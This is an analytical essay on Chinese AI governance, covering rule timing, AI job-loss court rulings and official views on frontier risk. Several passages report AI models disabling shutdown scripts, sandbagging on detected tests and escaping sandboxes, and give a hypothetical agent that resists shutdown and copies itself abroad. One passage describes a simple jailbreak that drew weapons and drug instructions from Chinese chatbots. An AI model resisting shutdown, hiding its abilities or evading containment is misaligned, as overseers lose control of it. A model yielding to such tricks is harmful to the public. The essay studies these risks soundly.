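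A rule can easily take a year to write, so an analyst can also match it to the state of the economy either when officials began it or when they finished. Singer and Sheehan place the rules on recommendation algorithms and deepfakes in the crackdown, but the recommendation rules took effect early in the 2022 slump and the deepfake rules just after it. The CAC had published a draft of the recommendation rules in August 2021, so the decision to regulate came during the rebound.

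There are also very few cases. If the government had tightened or loosened its rules at random in each of the three periods before 2025, it would still have had a one-in-eight chance of matching the theory in all three. The evidence is weaker than that figure suggests, because Singer and Sheehan chose where each period began and ended after seeing what the government did.

China's technological confidence fits the three periods better than its economic growth does. The government had few rules when it thought China was behind, tightened them when it thought China had caught up, and softened its plans after ChatGPT's release. This pattern favours the view that rivalry drives policy. It doesn't rule out that growth also influenced policy in 2023, because the slump, the shock of ChatGPT, the export controls and the protests against zero-Covid came within about a year of one another.

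### New rules in a weak economy

The years since 2025 are a better test, because worry about growth should have kept the rules lenient, while confidence in Chinese technology should have led the government to tighten them.

In March 2025, regulators adopted rules requiring providers to attach visible labels to AI-generated content and embed hidden identifying data in the file. Companies had to comply from September. The CAC had published its draft in September 2024, four months before DeepSeek released its R1 model. *Progressive AI regulation* (Zhang Linghan, 2026) explains that the rules extended a labelling system the CAC had created for deepfakes in 2022. The rules are better evidence that the CAC kept working through the slump than that DeepSeek's success led it to tighten regulation.

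The government's treatment of DeepSeek did change. Singer and Sheehan describe reports that officials in Zhejiang, the company's home province, began screening investors before they could meet its managers and told headhunters to stop recruiting its staff. Some employees reportedly had to hand over their passports because they knew things the state might classify as secret. The authorities also told leading AI researchers to avoid travelling to the United States.

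These controls restrict people and money, but not what DeepSeek builds. They probably make it harder for the company to raise funds abroad, though a ban on poaching its engineers may even help it. The government seems to have been protecting a valuable asset from foreign rivals, whereas with Ant it was humbling a company that had grown too powerful.

The strongest evidence of tightening came in July 2026, when rules on AI companions took effect. They cover services that imitate a human personality and offer "sustained emotional interaction", according to Xinhua's *China introduces rules to rein in AI companion bots* (2026). Providers must remind users to take a break after two hours, intervene when a user seems dependent or in crisis, and avoid encouraging addiction. They may not offer virtual partners to minors. A service needs a security assessment at launch and again when it passes a million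 registered users or 100,000 monthly active users.

The rules quickly affected large companies. Ten days before the deadline, Wency Chen (2026) reported in *Are we human?* that ByteDance and Alibaba had moved to disable the humanlike agents that users could customise in their chatbots.

Concern about children seems to explain these rules better than concern about growth or rivals. In a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 Chinese minors, cited by Xinhua, over 20% said they wanted to chat only with AI and not with real people. Guo Qian (2026) reports in the *Economic Information Daily* that the NDRC was one of the five bodies that issued the rules. The NDRC had little reason to object, because the rules exempt customer service, work, education and scientific research, the uses from which the government expects most of its growth.

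Elsewhere the authorities were lenient. The new Article 20 of the amended Cybersecurity Law commits the state to supporting AI innovation and to strengthening ethics, risk prevention and supervision. Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance* notes that the article creates no detailed duties for companies. In the autumn of 2026 the Supreme People's Court issued an opinion on liability for generative AI. Yablonskaya (2026) explains in *China AI Safety Regulation Monthly Monitor, Issue 2* that a person harmed by AI software must show that the provider was at fault, while the standard for robots is stricter. Gao Kang (2026) reported for the state news agency that on 26 November the National Data Administration proposed twelve measures to make it easier to train AI lawfully on existing data.

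The government kept adding binding rules while the economy was weak, so the simplest growth prediction fails. The narrower version, in which the Party accepts limits that protect another source of its legitimacy, fits the evidence better. The new rules deal with false information, secrets and the welfare of children, and they place few limits on factories, offices and laboratories. They didn't require the Party to give up a lot of growth, so we can't tell from them whether it would do so to protect another source of legitimacy.

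Some parts of the economy were also doing well. The *Hong Kong Economic Journal* (2026) reported that NDRC officials at a press conference in mid-2026 admitted to difficulties but said that growth had picked up in May and June and that AI-related industries were growing by more than 30% a year. Ren (2026) observed in *If China AI Is So Great, Why Aren't Its Tech Stocks?* that a series of AI companies had listed in Hong Kong by March. A regulator might feel free to impose new duties on an industry growing that fast even when shops and property developers are struggling.

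The CAC is not preparing to step back. In December 2026 its head, Zhuang Rongwen (2026), wrote in *Qiushi* that its work now extended beyond online information to data, algorithms, large models and AI agents. He repeated Xi's November 2025 warning to the Politburo, the Party's top decision-making body, that if the Party fails the test of the internet, it will also fail the test of staying in power for the long term. Xi demanded more control despite the weak economy.

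### The AI law that keeps slipping

China still has no general AI law. Interest in one grew during the crackdown, but after ChatGPT's release the government put the law off and made smaller changes to its existing rules. Singer and Sheehan link the delay to the drive for development. A single law would have fixed obligations across the industry at a time when leaders wanted companies to catch up, and it would have been harder to revise than interim measures.

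The legal scholars Zhi Zhenfeng and Dai Xin give another reason for delaying a general AI law, one that would make sense at any rate of economic growth. In China Daily's *AI governance calls for effective legislation* (2026), they argue that China should regulate particular uses first because AI's risks differ so much between industries. A general law can follow once courts, local governments and pilot schemes have provided experience.

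If a weak economy explains the delay, the AI law should come after a recovery, but if legal caution explains it, the law should come once regulators have learned enough. Official plans give mixed signals about the timing. In May 2025 the law did not move up the State Council's annual agenda, according to Trivium China's *Still no timeline for an AI Law* (2025). A year later the State Council promised to speed up "comprehensive legislation" for the healthy development of AI. Yet the translation in China IP Law Update's *China State Council's 2026 Legislative Work Plan* lists 14 draft laws for submission to the legislature and another 28 in preparation, but no AI law.

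The promises have since become more definite. On 3 November 2026, Wang Ruomeng, an NDRC official, said the government would speed up work on a "foundational" and comprehensive AI law and create safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems (Caixin, *China to Accelerate Work on Comprehensive AI Legislation*, 2026). The legislature had put AI legislation in its plans for 2025 and 2026, but Legal 500 found no official draft.

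An AI law would not necessarily signal tighter regulation. Zhi and Dai want lawmakers to start by removing barriers to development, and the first item on their list for the next three to five years is making data, algorithms and computing power easier to share. Wang made his promise at a briefing that was mostly about using AI to create growth. A weak economy could therefore be the reason such a law passed. Whether leaders had become more willing to restrict AI would depend on what the law forbade, and above all on whether it applied to companies before they released a model.

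### Duties on services and limits on training

Almost all of China's binding AI rules apply when a company offers a product or service to the public. The recommendation rules cover platforms, the deepfake and labelling rules cover content and those who provide or spread it, and the companion rules cover chatbots with a personality. Zhang Linghan says the 2023 measures focus on services, particularly content security, while leaving room for development "at the model level".

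Some rules do apply to training, such as the 2023 requirements on the sources and quality of a public chatbot's training data. They affect what a model learns and can make training slower or more expensive, but they don't limit how capable the model may become.

Ethics review comes closer to limiting research. Since December 2023, institutions have had to get outside expert review for certain AI projects, including models that could mobilise public opinion, and highly autonomous decision-making systems for use where safety or health is at risk. A reviewer could in principle stop such a project. But the requirement depends on what a system is for, so a general-purpose model does not need outside review just because it is powerful.

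Other guidance on development is voluntary. TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026), prepared under the CAC's direction, includes a chapter of safety guidelines for researching and building models. It also calls innovation the "first priority". Richard Chen reported in July that the authorities had started work on a benchmark for testing the safety of models (*China works on AI safety benchmark as regulators target large model risks*, 2026). A benchmark restricts nobody by itself, but regulators could later use it in a binding rule, for example by requiring a minimum score before a company could continue training.

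None of these measures caps the computing power a company may use, requires a licence to train a frontier model or delays the next frontier model. The government sometimes discourages companies from building computing centres, but for economic reasons. At the mid-2026 press conference, an NDRC spokesman warned against everyone rushing to build at once, though he expected about 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in the national computing network by 2030.

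China has thus had no limits on frontier training that it could adjust as the economy changed. The growth view, the rivalry view, and the view that officials do not yet believe in the danger would all predict this absence.

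## What China does when AI threatens jobs

AI is most likely to bring growth into conflict with stability through its effect on jobs. Singer argues in *How China's AI diffusion plan could backfire* that the danger grows as the plan succeeds, because the faster AI spreads through the economy, the less time the government has to help people who lose their jobs. In the short term, Singer worries most about graduates with good science and engineering degrees, who did what the education system required and may find that the jobs have gone.

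### The Wuhan robotaxi dispute

For decades, Chinese officials had good reason to think that economic growth would make up for job losses. State-owned companies laid off 25 million people between 1998 and 2001, yet GDP per person rose about 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, and most people became much better off. Sheehan thinks officials expected AI to follow the same pattern.

According to Sheehan, a dispute over driverless taxis in Wuhan helped change their minds. Baidu began rolling out robotaxis there in 2024. In late June, a local taxi company published a letter accusing technology companies of "snatching the rice bowls" of drivers, a common Chinese expression for taking someone's livelihood. The letter was mostly about ride-hailing apps, but people on social media focused on the lines about robotaxis. A couple of weeks later, a Baidu car hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who escaped serious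 injury, and the threat to drivers' jobs became a top trending topic.

Someone also told Sheehan that taxi drivers had organised a kind of strike, repeatedly hailing robotaxis and cancelling at the last minute until they paralysed the service. Sheehan searched for evidence and found none. The story may be a rumour, or censors may have removed every mention of it. If it is true, it would help explain why officials reacted so strongly to a brief online argument, since the Party pays close attention to workers who act together.

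Several influential people in Chinese AI policy independently told Sheehan that the Wuhan dispute made officials take job losses seriously. Their agreement is better evidence than a single account, but in a small policy community they may have heard the story from each other. The job market was already poor, some employers had cut pay, and the first major policy document to address the problem came out more than a year after the dispute. Wuhan may therefore have become the standard example of a worry that had several causes.

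Two small surveys by Sheehan point to the same change. In early 2024 and again in early 2026, about a dozen Chinese specialists who inform government and company policy ranked seven AI risks by how much each worried them over the coming decade. Jobs rose from sixth place to second, just behind misinformation and far ahead of the other five risks. Sheehan calls the surveys very unscientific, since the participants were not a random sample and may not have said what they really thought. A few people can also shift the ranking in such a small group. Still, a rise of four places is large, and official documents changed in the same direction. In 2026 the specialists were also much less worried about catastrophic risk, another of the seven, than about jobs.

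There are also rumours that He Lifeng, a vice-premier who led the NDRC until 2023, became personally worried about AI and employment and commissioned a study. Singer has heard of an NDRC study too, but Singer and Sheehan are colleagues and may share sources.

### Early plans and a voluntary standard

AI Plus tells officials to strengthen "employment risk assessments" of AI applications, steer innovation towards areas that could create jobs, and reduce the harm to employment. Sheehan at first thought the call for assessments was empty language. But a couple of months later, a standards group finalised a national standard that included guidance on assessing how generative AI applications affect jobs. The guidance is very general, and companies do not have to follow it.

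Official descriptions of the problem also became blunter. The first version of the AI Safety Governance Framework, in 2024, mentioned only that AI was "transforming traditional views on employment". The second version, in September 2025, described "a significant decline in demand for traditional labor".

China's Five-Year Plan of March 2026 directs officials to "comprehensively address" the effects of AI and other new technologies on employment and to set up a system for evaluating employment, but it gives employers no new duties.

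### Courts and dismissed workers

Courts and arbitrators have imposed the clearest burdens on companies. Chinese law gives employers only a few grounds for dismissing a worker who has done nothing wrong. One is a "major change in the objective circumstances" that makes the employment contract impossible to perform, and several employers have argued that replacing a worker with AI qualifies.

Arbitrators in Beijing rejected this argument in a case that the city's labour bureau published in December 2025. The worker, Liu, had collected map data by hand since 2009. The company switched to automated collection in early 2024, closed Liu's department and dismissed Liu at the end of the year. As Caixin's *Chinese Courts Rule Companies Cannot Fire Workers Simply to Replace Them* (2026) explains, Beijing's guidelines reserve the exception for events that a company can neither predict nor control,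 such as a natural disaster. The arbitrators found that the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not shift the risk of that choice onto Liu.

A Hangzhou court reached the same conclusion in the case of Zhou, who earned 25,000 yuan a month checking the output of AI models until his employer decided that AI could do the checking. The company offered him a lower position at 15,000 yuan and dismissed him when he refused. According to eHangzhou's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), the court held that the offer was unreasonable because the pay cut was so large. In the *Internet Law Review*, the legal commentator Zhang Ying (2026) describes a similar ruling in Guangzhou in favour of a graphic designer. The designer's employer still employed other designers and had offered no training in working with AI.

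Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000* reports that the Hangzhou court ordered the company to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan. That is about ten months' salary. The company had offered him 311,695 yuan when it dismissed him, and published accounts do not make clear whether the award was in addition to that offer. The salary saved by dismissing Zhou would cover the award in less than a year, so an employer confident in its AI might decide that breaking the law was worth the money.

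Employers can also avoid the issue by giving another reason for a dismissal. Zhang Ying points out that if a company cites poor performance or a reorganisation, judges mostly check whether it followed the correct procedure. If three people using AI can do the work of ten, the company can remove seven without abolishing the job, which makes it hard for any of the seven to prove that AI was the cause. As a result, companies that admit to replacing people with AI are the most likely to lose in court.

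Each ruling binds only the parties to the case, and other Chinese courts do not formally have to follow it. But the government wanted other employers to notice. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) calls the Hangzhou decision an implicit warning to them and counts it as the third such case the government had publicised. The judges were applying ordinary labour law and might have ruled the same way without any policy on AI. The government's decision to publicise the Hangzhou case three days before International Workers' Day is therefore better evidence of what it wanted than the ruling itself.

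### The guidelines of October 2026

In June 2026 the State Council issued a five-year employment plan that made avoiding large-scale unemployment its bottom line and tied jobs to the country's long-term order and stability. The council also told officials to track the jobs that AI creates and destroys, which The Next Web's *China's new five-year plan makes tracking AI's hit to jobs* calls a "political hedge" behind the expansion of AI.

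More detailed guidelines from the State Council's General Office followed on 23 October, with 18 tasks in six areas. Many of the tasks promote AI. The office first tells officials to press on with AI Plus, then calls for finance for AI start-ups, cheaper AI tools for small companies and new AI occupations.

Other tasks are meant to slow job losses. Officials should introduce AI first in dangerous work and where labour is scarce, and be careful about how far and how fast it spreads in labour-intensive industries. The General Office encourages companies to try an "unemployment buffer period", in which they warn affected workers in advance and help them move to other jobs. When officials review certain AI projects that could cause large job losses, they should also assess the employment risk. Their contingency plans for mass unemployment should include AI.

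Zhang Ying notes that the guidelines contain no definition of a large employment shock, no method for assessing one and no penalties. They instruct officials but create no legal duties for companies.

| Measure | Binding on companies? | Cost to companies |
|---|---|---|
| AI Plus clause, August 2025 | No | None directly |
| Standard on risk assessment, late 2025 | No | Staff time, for companies that use it |
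| Five-Year Plan passage, March 2026 | No | None directly |
| Rulings on dismissal, 2024–2026 | Yes, for the companies in each case, and all employers must obey the underlying law | Compensation, and pressure to retrain or reassign workers |
| State Council guidelines, October 2026 | No | Advance notice, retraining and slower project reviews, if officials press for them |

Companies may spend much more than this voluntarily. The online retailer JD.com plans to send 700,000 delivery and other manual workers to vocational schools to learn robot maintenance. Zhang Ying reports that this work will probably provide only about 10,000 jobs, enough for one in seventy of those workers, and that most employers could not afford such a scheme.

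### Managing fear

China's leaders worry about both job losses and the public's fear of them. In Wuhan, public anger spread after one letter and a minor accident, long before robotaxis could have replaced most of the city's drivers. Households that fear losing work may also save more, while the Five-Year Plan depends on higher household spending.

State media have therefore tried to calm people down. In early 2026, the *Science and Technology Daily* ran an article on China's craze for the AI agent OpenClaw, headlined "AI Must be Controllable, and Technological Anxiety Must Also be Controllable". Sheehan reports that the newspaper asked technology companies not to exaggerate what AI could do and told online platforms to stop warning people that they would fall behind without it. A commentary on the state-run site Huanqiu, *Seizing Three Employment Opportunities*, responded to worries about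 AI by reporting 3.5 openings for every qualified AI specialist. The October guidelines also tell labour and planning officials to step up publicity.

Reassurance is easy to offer and does not slow the adoption of AI, so it appeals to a government that wants both growth and calm. But state-backed enthusiasm for AI is partly responsible for the anxiety. Chinese media and video platforms spent much of 2025 telling people that learning the latest AI tool would get them a well-paid job, and people with stagnant careers heard this as a warning. A shortage of AI engineers also does little to reassure taxi drivers. In August 2026, after the best-known rulings, *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (Pak, 2026) reported that workers were still anxious.

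### Why not compensate people?

A government could let companies automate freely, tax the profits and pay the people who lost their jobs. This could preserve most of the growth and reduce public anger. Xi Jinping's views make this difficult in China. In a 2021 speech he criticised Latin American countries whose welfare systems, he said, had created "a group of lazy people with unearned incomes", and a 2022 article under his name in *Qiushi* warned against the "idleness-breeding trap of welfarism". Part of his objection is practical, since a state that promises more than it can afford will disappoint people later. Sheehan thinks Xi also has a firmer ideological objection, and that his rise through a brutally competitive system may have contributed to it.

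The October guidelines reflect these limits. They say eligible workers who lose their jobs should receive unemployment insurance in full and on time, along with training and careers advice, but create no new payment for people displaced by AI. Some Chinese scholars want more support, including Liu Enzhi of Tsinghua University, who called for a safety net that would give displaced workers a stable income while they changed jobs, according to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026).

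Without generous public compensation, more of the burden falls on employers. A company that has to retrain or keep paying a worker it no longer needs is in effect providing welfare. This suits a leadership that dislikes handouts, but it protects only people who already have an employment contract. It doesn't help graduates, the group that worries Singer most, if companies never hire them because AI can do the work.

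### Friction for employers, freedom for laboratories

Sheehan guesses that the authorities see the restrictions on dismissal as a way to slow the transition and gain time. None of the 18 tasks limits how capable a model may become or how a laboratory may train it. Restricting dismissals rather than models is a reasonable way to protect jobs, because existing models can already do work like Zhou's. Delaying the next model would not have saved his job, but a rule on dismissal might have. However, such rules do not protect against loss of control, which could begin inside a laboratory before any employer had used the model.

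The employment measures support the idea that China's leaders will accept some limits on AI to protect stability, even in a weak economy. Some secondhand evidence also suggests that officials feared unrest before they wrote the measures. But the measures have slowed growth only slightly, and the leaders have not had to choose between keeping order and keeping up with the United States.

The measures are also new, and Chinese regulators often start with vague or voluntary requirements and tighten them later. The 2025 labelling rules, for example, grew out of a 2021 requirement that regulators hardly enforced. Zhang Ying expects employment assessments to become a practical compliance duty within one or two years. PolicyCN's *Two Sessions delegate proposes AI employment impact assessments* reports that Ma Yide, a member of the national legislature, has already proposed a formal system of assessments.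 The October guidelines make the assessments part of existing project reviews, so officials could eventually use an assessment to delay or refuse a project.

Competition could make it harder for China to protect jobs from AI. If foreign rivals automate faster, Chinese companies may be unable to keep workers they do not need, and courts may come under pressure to allow layoffs. Sheehan suggests that China's dominance of global supply chains might protect its manufacturers from some of this competitive pressure.

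Strict rules on replacing workers could eventually affect frontier AI too. Companies would pay less for a powerful model if they could not use it to cut staff, so laboratories would have less money to train the next one. This side effect would be weak for any laboratory with government support or customers abroad.

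## Does China's control of content and users extend to the risks of frontier AI?

China does not limit how capable its laboratories' models can be, but it closely supervises what chatbots tell the public. Companies must register their services, test them, and correct them when they produce banned content. This system might also protect people from the risks of frontier AI, depending on which dangers officials have in mind when they call for safe AI.

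### What "safe" and "controllable" mean

Chinese has one word, *anquan*, for both safety and security. It appears in the title of the AI Safety Governance Framework and in the name of the Ministry of State Security. English speakers often use "AI safety" for preventing accidents and "AI security" for stopping attackers. A Chinese official who calls for *anquan* may mean either of these or the security of Party rule.

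Officials often pair *anquan* with "controllable", which leaves open whether the system's operator, the state, or humanity as a whole is in control. Two invented cases show how one of these can have control while another does not.

Suppose a dissident downloads a Chinese chatbot whose developer has published its weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves. The dissident removes the political filters and uses the chatbot to write leaflets. The dissident has full control of the chatbot and can switch it off at any time, but the state no longer controls it.

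Suppose a company uses an AI agent to manage its servers. The agent has never produced a forbidden sentence, but when an engineer tries to shut it down, it disables the shutdown program and keeps running. The company has lost control, though officials could still cut the power. If the agent then copies itself to computers in several countries, China's government can't stop it either, and perhaps nobody can.

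| Case | Operator in control? | Chinese state in control? | Could people stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered chatbot on a dissident's laptop | Yes | No | Yes |
| Agent that resists shutdown in one data centre | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same agent after copying itself abroad | No | No | Perhaps not |

A censor would object to the chatbot but might see nothing wrong with the agent. Official promises of "controllable" AI are therefore uninformative unless officials also say which danger they mean, such as hostile users, foreign models or the AI itself.

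### Three versions of a safety framework

TC260, the technical committee that the CAC directs, released the first AI Safety Governance Framework on 9 September 2024, according to SESEC's *AI Safety Governance Framework (Version 1.0)* (2024). The framework contained China's first explicit official scenario for losing control of AI, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026). TC260 could not rule out that a future AI would acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humans for control.

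In the second version, from September 2025, TC260 added that AI might make a sudden, unexpectedly large leap in intelligence before seeking power. It also made "preventing loss of control" a governing principle. An expert commentary on the CAC's website explained that the principle was meant to guard against threats to human survival. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, saw growing concern about loss of control and the abuse of open-source models.

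Officials may also have had a commercial motive. Alex Colville of the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media and politics, found an accompanying expert commentary that said the framework would win international trust and help Chinese AI expand abroad. Officials could want both safety and exports, but the framework's wording alone might be enough to reassure foreign customers.

Xinhua's *《人工智能安全治理框架3.0》发布* (2026) reports that the third version came out on 14 September 2026 and that TC260 worked on it with research institutes and companies. This time TC260 treated some of the danger as already present. It cited industry reports of models that disabled shutdown scripts, deliberately performed worse when they detected a test, or broke out of isolated test environments into real computer systems. It also warned that AI was beginning to improve itself and might develop at a speed and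 in a direction beyond what humans could foresee and control.

The Straits Times reports that agents escaped from OpenAI and carried out an intrusion in July 2026, and that Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, bypassed a British testing sandbox in August. After the Kimi K3 incident, Chinese officials could no longer treat such behaviour as a purely American problem.

Besides risks from the AI itself, TC260 listed criminals who use AI for cyberattacks and countries that use export controls to cut off supplies of chips and software. All three versions of its framework are voluntary, but the law professor Wen Yuheng says in China Daily's *Safety framework covering AI agent risks necessary* (2026) that regulators may use the third as a benchmark when they supervise companies.

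### Guidelines for agents and Xi's statements

The CAC and other bodies had made more specific demands in May 2026, in guidelines on AI agents. Under these, developers should get better at detecting, blocking and recovering from improper behaviour by an agent, and users should keep the final say over its decisions. The guidelines list "operational loss of control" alongside data poisoning, manipulated algorithms and software flaws, so they cover agents that go wrong by themselves as well as agents that someone has attacked.

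These guidelines come closest to dealing with the server agent in the invented case. An engineer who can interrupt an agent has some protection, but the agent might evade interruption. The developer would have to test for this, and the agent might behave well only because it had detected the test.

Xi Jinping has called for control of AI in increasingly broad terms. In April 2025 he told the Politburo that China needed technical monitoring, early warning and emergency response to keep AI safe, reliable and controllable (Zhang, Kodama et al., *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China*, 2026). In January 2026 he warned officials that AI must not "spiral out of control". That July, he said at the World AI Conference in Shanghai that AI must always remain under human control (Beijing Review, *Xi offers four observations on AI development, governance*, 2026).

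"Human control" is broader than control by the state, although Xi may assume that in China the Party would exercise that control. He also asked how people should live with machines that begin to think, and called AI a new engine of world growth, according to the text in People's Daily (2026). In the speech, he set no requirements for companies.

Xi's statements still affect the officials below him. TC260 opened the third framework by repeating a passage from his July speech almost word for word, and promised to look for answers to the questions he had raised. Official texts that repeat the same phrases are therefore not independent signs of concern. The examples of models resisting shutdown are more informative, because TC260 had to choose them itself.

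### The security minister's six risks

Chen Yixin, the Minister of State Security, described a very different set of dangers in an essay published on 13 September 2026, one day before the third framework. He named six main risks, including one to the political regime, according to *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* (Rao, 2026).

China Daily's *Minister calls for AI risk control system* (2026) reports Chen's warning that hostile forces were using generative AI and automated accounts to spread political rumours and stir up conflict cheaply. He said foreign intelligence agencies were using AI to collect secrets, and careless Chinese users were sending sensitive data abroad through foreign AI products. He also said AI was making cyberattacks easier and changing warfare, and some countries were denying others advanced technology. Chen thought AI was developing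 faster than laws and ethical standards.

People or foreign states cause almost all of these dangers. The Straits Times reports that Chen did name two models as possible threats to China's critical infrastructure, but both were American (Anthropic's Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber). An attacker could use such a model without anyone losing control of it.

Puel (2026) concludes in *La grande peur de Xi face à l'IA* that the Party worries mainly about how AI could affect its political control. Catherine Thorbecke similarly argues in The Straits Times' *AI Armageddon looks different from China* (2026) that people using AI to tear society apart is a more immediate fear for China's government than rogue AI.

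Chen's essay is good evidence of what his ministry fears but weaker evidence of what the whole leadership fears, because a counter-espionage minister would be expected to write about spies. The essay appeared in a magazine published by the CAC, which was also directing work on the third framework. The same regulator helped publish two accounts of the danger within two days, which supports the view that China's policy depends partly on which ministry is speaking.

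Chen did ask for measures that could help with loss of control, such as a national platform to monitor AI risks and warn of them early. He also wanted laws on AI research and development, because most existing rules apply only once a company offers a service.

### The *Qiushi* article

*Qiushi*'s November article went further than Chen by describing an AI with goals of its own as a threat to human survival. Its term for an intelligence explosion, *zhineng baofa*, is slightly ambiguous, and jacquesthibs notes that some Chinese readers take it to mean a looser "intelligence burst". Even on that reading, the danger comes from the AI itself, whether or not a user is hostile.

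The article proposed no slowdown, although Party media had already carried an argument for one. In February 2026 the AI researcher Zeng Yi argued in an interview with a *People's Daily* commentator that safety should come first with superintelligence. China Daily ran the interview in *Superintelligence development* (2026) under the words "Better slow than sorry". Zeng, who works at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, was not announcing policy, but the Party's main newspaper was willing to interview him.

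| Text | Issuer | What it asks of developers | Source of danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Framework 1.0, September 2024 | TC260 | Voluntary safeguards | Misuse, and a possible future AI |
| Framework 2.0, September 2025 | TC260 | Voluntary safeguards | Misuse of open models, and AI itself |
| Agent guidelines, May 2026 | CAC and other bodies | Ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour | Attackers, software flaws and the agents themselves |
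| Shanghai speech, July 2026 | Xi Jinping | Nothing specific | AI that escapes human control |
| Essay, 13 September 2026 | Chen Yixin | Nothing yet, but calls for reviews and new laws | Hostile users, foreign states and foreign models |
| Framework 3.0, 14 September 2026 | TC260 | Voluntary safeguards | AI itself, misuse and export controls |
| Article, November 2026 | *Qiushi* | Nothing | AI itself |

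Official concern about AI itself has grown, but mostly in texts that do not bind companies. This would count against the view that governments afraid of losing control will restrict AI if China's leaders saw loss of control over AI as a threat to their rule, had a workable way to reduce that risk, and did nothing. The texts do not show that they saw it as a threat to their rule. *Qiushi* discussed the survival of humanity, while Chen discussed the survival of the regime but worried about human enemies. An AI that threatened everyone would threaten the Party too, but none of these texts gives that as a reason to limit frontier models.

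### What companies must test

The binding tests focus on a model's output. Zhang, Kodama and colleagues explain that to pass the security assessment under the 2023 measures, a provider must show that its model upholds core socialist values, avoids discrimination, respects people's rights and is reasonably reliable.

A national standard of April 2025 turns these duties into detailed tests. It covers 31 kinds of risk in five groups: content, discrimination, commercial fairness, individual rights and service reliability. Companies must check training data as well as answers, and continue monitoring after launch. The standard is formally only recommended, but it sets out how companies can meet the binding measures. None of the five groups covers whether a model can copy itself or resist shutdown.

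The government has separately begun to plan for AI emergencies. In February 2025 it put AI security incidents in its national emergency plan, alongside earthquakes and infectious diseases. TC260 then issued a guide for companies that sorts incidents into ten types and four levels of severity, and recommends automatic monitoring of a model's inputs and outputs. Zhang and colleagues see the addition to the national plan as a sign that officials take catastrophic AI risks seriously. It may be, but the guide covers many ordinary security problems, and a company can prepare for those, such as a stolen password, without preparing for an AI that escapes human control.

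### Voluntary promises and a safety association

Seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, ByteDance and DeepSeek, have promised to do more than the rules require. In December 2024 they signed safety commitments organised by a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before release and keep testing them afterwards, including by red teaming, in which testers try to make a model misbehave. They also promised "alignment checks", which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

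Five more companies joined when the commitments were updated in July 2025. Under the new text, companies should pay more attention to the abuse of AI in "frontier fields", which may refer to weapons. This again treats users as the source of danger. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for the ability to replicate themselves and carry out cyberattacks, but it did not publish the results, so outsiders cannot tell whether it would have delayed a dangerous model.

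The most demanding Chinese proposal came from the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a non-profit research institute, and Concordia AI, an AI safety social enterprise. Their July 2025 framework sets "yellow lines", at which a developer should add safeguards and oversight, and "red lines", at which it may have to restrict release or stop further development. One red line is making it easier to acquire and spread harmful biological agents, and the framework also sets thresholds for loss of control. A developer that followed the framework would have to decide in advance when to stop, but following it is voluntary.

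The China AI Safety and Development Association, launched in February 2025, does not fill this gap. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) describes it as China's counterpart to the British and US AI safety institutes. Unlike them, it does not test frontier models itself. It is a network of universities, laboratories and government research centres whose main job is to represent China abroad and advise the government.

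Some of the association's members do test models, including the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence. Their tests range from whether a model harms China's national image to whether it would help someone make dangerous chemicals. Singer and colleagues find the quality of this work sometimes unclear. They also think the government supports the association mainly to gain a place in international discussions.

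The association may matter more through its people, who include Andrew Yao, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and Xue Lan, an adviser to the State Council. Both signed an international statement in September 2024 calling for institutions to prepare for AI emergencies. Seven months later Xi called for early warning and emergency response, and Singer and colleagues suggest that this group may have influenced him. The timing is consistent with that, but the emergency plan of February 2025 shows that other officials were already working on the subject.

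### Could censorship tools limit dangerous models?

Some people think China's content controls give it a head start in regulating frontier AI. To stop a dangerous model, a government must know that the model exists, test it, and be able to order its developer to withdraw it. China already does all three for public chatbots. Zhang and colleagues think regulators could extend the system to catastrophic risks, and note that the numerical pass marks in the 2025 standard show regulators are willing to set measurable requirements. They recommend making tests for dangerous capabilities compulsory and requiring each frontier developer to decide beforehand what it will do if a model exceeds a threshold.

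The restriction condition shows why an existing regulatory system might matter. Suppose half the risk comes from released services and half from unreleased models in laboratories, and that better tests before release would catch 40% of the dangerous services. The tests would then remove only 20% of the total risk. With the first section's numbers, that saves the ruler 0.6 points, too little to justify losing 1 point by creating a new system of regulation. But if companies already register and test their services, the ruler might lose only 0.3 points by adding new tests, and so would add them. These numbers are invented, but they show how content controls could reduce the ruler's losses from adopting frontier safety rules without making those rules very effective.

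Content controls also transfer better to some AI risks than to others. A company that has trained its chatbot to refuse questions about the Tiananmen protests can use similar training and filters to make it refuse questions about anthrax. But filtering an agent's text does little to stop it from disabling a shutdown program. To address that risk, testers need to give the agent realistic tasks and tools, watch what it does, and consider that it may be hiding its abilities.

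### Do political tests distract from dangerous capabilities?

Colville's tests of Chinese chatbots in late 2025 suggest that the head start had not helped much even with dangerous answers. In about five minutes, a simple trick that people had used on ChatGPT three years earlier got DeepSeek-R1 and Alibaba's Qwen-3-Max to give instructions for producing fentanyl, anthrax and explosives. OpenAI had closed the loophole, and it terminated the testers' accounts after they tried one such prompt. According to Colville, DeepSeek's own technical papers show that such tricks worked on its model up to three times as often as on comparable models from Alibaba, Anthropic or OpenAI.

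Colville argues that China puts national strategy before safety. This is a reasonable explanation for the failures, but the tests do not show that political censorship caused them. DeepSeek may have had too few safety staff or cared less about safety. A better experiment would use the same trick to request both weapons instructions and forbidden political content. If the models refused only the political requests, the companies had probably focused on political filtering. If the models answered both, their safeguards were weak in general. The tests are also about a year old, and Chinese developers may have fixed these faults since.

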